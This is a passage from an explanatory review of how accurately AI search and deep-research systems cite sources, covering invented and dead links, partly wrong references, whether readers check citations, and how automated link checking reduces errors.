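The exact rates may be unreliable. GPT-5's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments in a check of 100. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about six citations, so an accuracy of 58% means three or four accurate citations per report. Yet the other figure implies that most reports had no supported statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements GPT-5 had labelled irrelevant.

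A report with well-supported statements can still be one-sided. GPT-5's agent had by far the best-supported statements, but 54.7% of its answers to debate questions presented only one side.

Some errors arise after the search has succeeded. In many agents, one model, the orchestrator, combines notes from several others. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an orchestrator that paraphrased a note citing Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation, leaving the claim without a source. In another case, the report used information from a note that cited one World Bank document but cited a different one, which sends readers to the wrong document.

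### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten search and research systems. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. Five of the ten systems show the range:

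| System | Links tested | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

A dead link suggests that the system found a real page, perhaps through an outdated index, while an invented link suggests that the model generated the address itself. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but a link to a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the estimate up.

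References to journal articles can be partly wrong. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references. ChatGPT-5 had invented 7.1% of them, and 49.3% were correct in every detail. Most of the rest described real articles but had errors, such as a wrong title or database number, that make an article harder to find.

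Tools may be more likely to invent references when asked for longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of cardiology searches, found that no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place.

### Do readers look?

The evidence about readers is much thinner. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to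 see the web address.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that even random citations raised trust. After adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so all the results look more certain than they are.

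The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is more likely due to chance differences between the groups than to participants checking the citations. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and in the rest they had no way to tell which kind they had. To cause the gap alone, checking would have had to lower trust by nearly three points in the answers they checked, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. If the gap is due to chance, an irrelevant citation may raise trust about as much as a relevant one as long as nobody looks at it.

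The 9.8% figure probably overstates how often people check sources, because it counts moving the mouse over a citation number, which shows the address but not the page. The study did not measure whether anyone read a source. Still, 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least once, including 58% of those who saw five citations and 25% of those who saw one.

Participants tended to trust an answer less when they checked its citations, but this may be because doubt led them to check. Their ratings of later answers did not fall significantly after a check, even when the links were random.

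Haofei Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied. These figures suggest that many people stop at the summary, though they don't isolate clicks on an overview's own citations.

### How many errors does a reader catch?

Suppose a reader sees *n* claims, of which a share *u* lack support. The reader checks the sources of a share *c*, chosen without regard to whether they are supported, and has a chance *d* of noticing the problem when there is one. Then

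```
caught = n × u × c × d
missed = n × u × (1 − c × d)
```

The table applies this to 1,000 claims. An M marks a measured input and an A an assumed one.

| Case | Unsupported | Checked | Noticed if checked | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 11% (M) | 9.8% (M) | 100% (A) | 11 | 99 |
| AI Overviews, imperfect reader | 11% (M) | 9.8% (M) | 70% (A) | 8 | 102 |
| GPT-4o on medical questions | 30% (M) | 9.8% (M) | 100% (A) | 29 | 271 |
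| AI Overviews, diligent reader | 11% (M) | 50% (A) | 100% (A) | 55 | 55 |

The measured inputs come from different studies of different systems, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The first row overstates how effectively readers check answers, because it counts a glance at one web address as a check of the whole answer and assumes that every check succeeds. In the medical case, a reader would also have to read every source in the answer to confirm that a statement has no support.

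The share of errors caught is *c* × *d*, whatever the error rate. At present levels, more accurate citations would therefore help more than getting readers to check more often. In the first row, halving the error rate would remove about 50 missed errors, while doubling the checking rate would remove 11.

The usefulness ratings in the 2023 audit give little reason to expect that readers can tell which claims need checking. If they were twice as likely to check an unsupported claim as a supported one, the same number of checks would catch 19 errors instead of 11.

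### What citations make possible

A low checking rate is less worrying when many people read the same text. If each of 20 readers independently had a 9.8% chance of checking a given claim, the chance that at least one would check it would be 87%. One careful reader can then correct a published report for everyone else, but a private chatbot answer usually has only one reader.

Citations also make some errors easier to expose. Rao and colleagues mention a New York lawyer sanctioned in 2023 over a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. Without the citation, they would have to research the point of law to find out that the claim was baseless.

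Software can check every link. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify about 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept returning links that the tool had already rejected. The tool accepts any page that loads, so it cannot detect a real page that is unrelated to the claim.

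Checking support is harder to automate, but even an imperfect checker could direct readers to the claims most likely to be unsupported. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and keep the effort of checking low. Suppose an automatic checker flags 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones (both rates assumed). Among 1,000 AI Overview claims, it would flag 77 of the 110 unsupported claims and 89 of the 890 supported ones. More than half of its warnings would be false, but a reader who checked all 166 flagged claims could find up to 77 unsupported ones, compared with about 18 from checking 166 claims at random.
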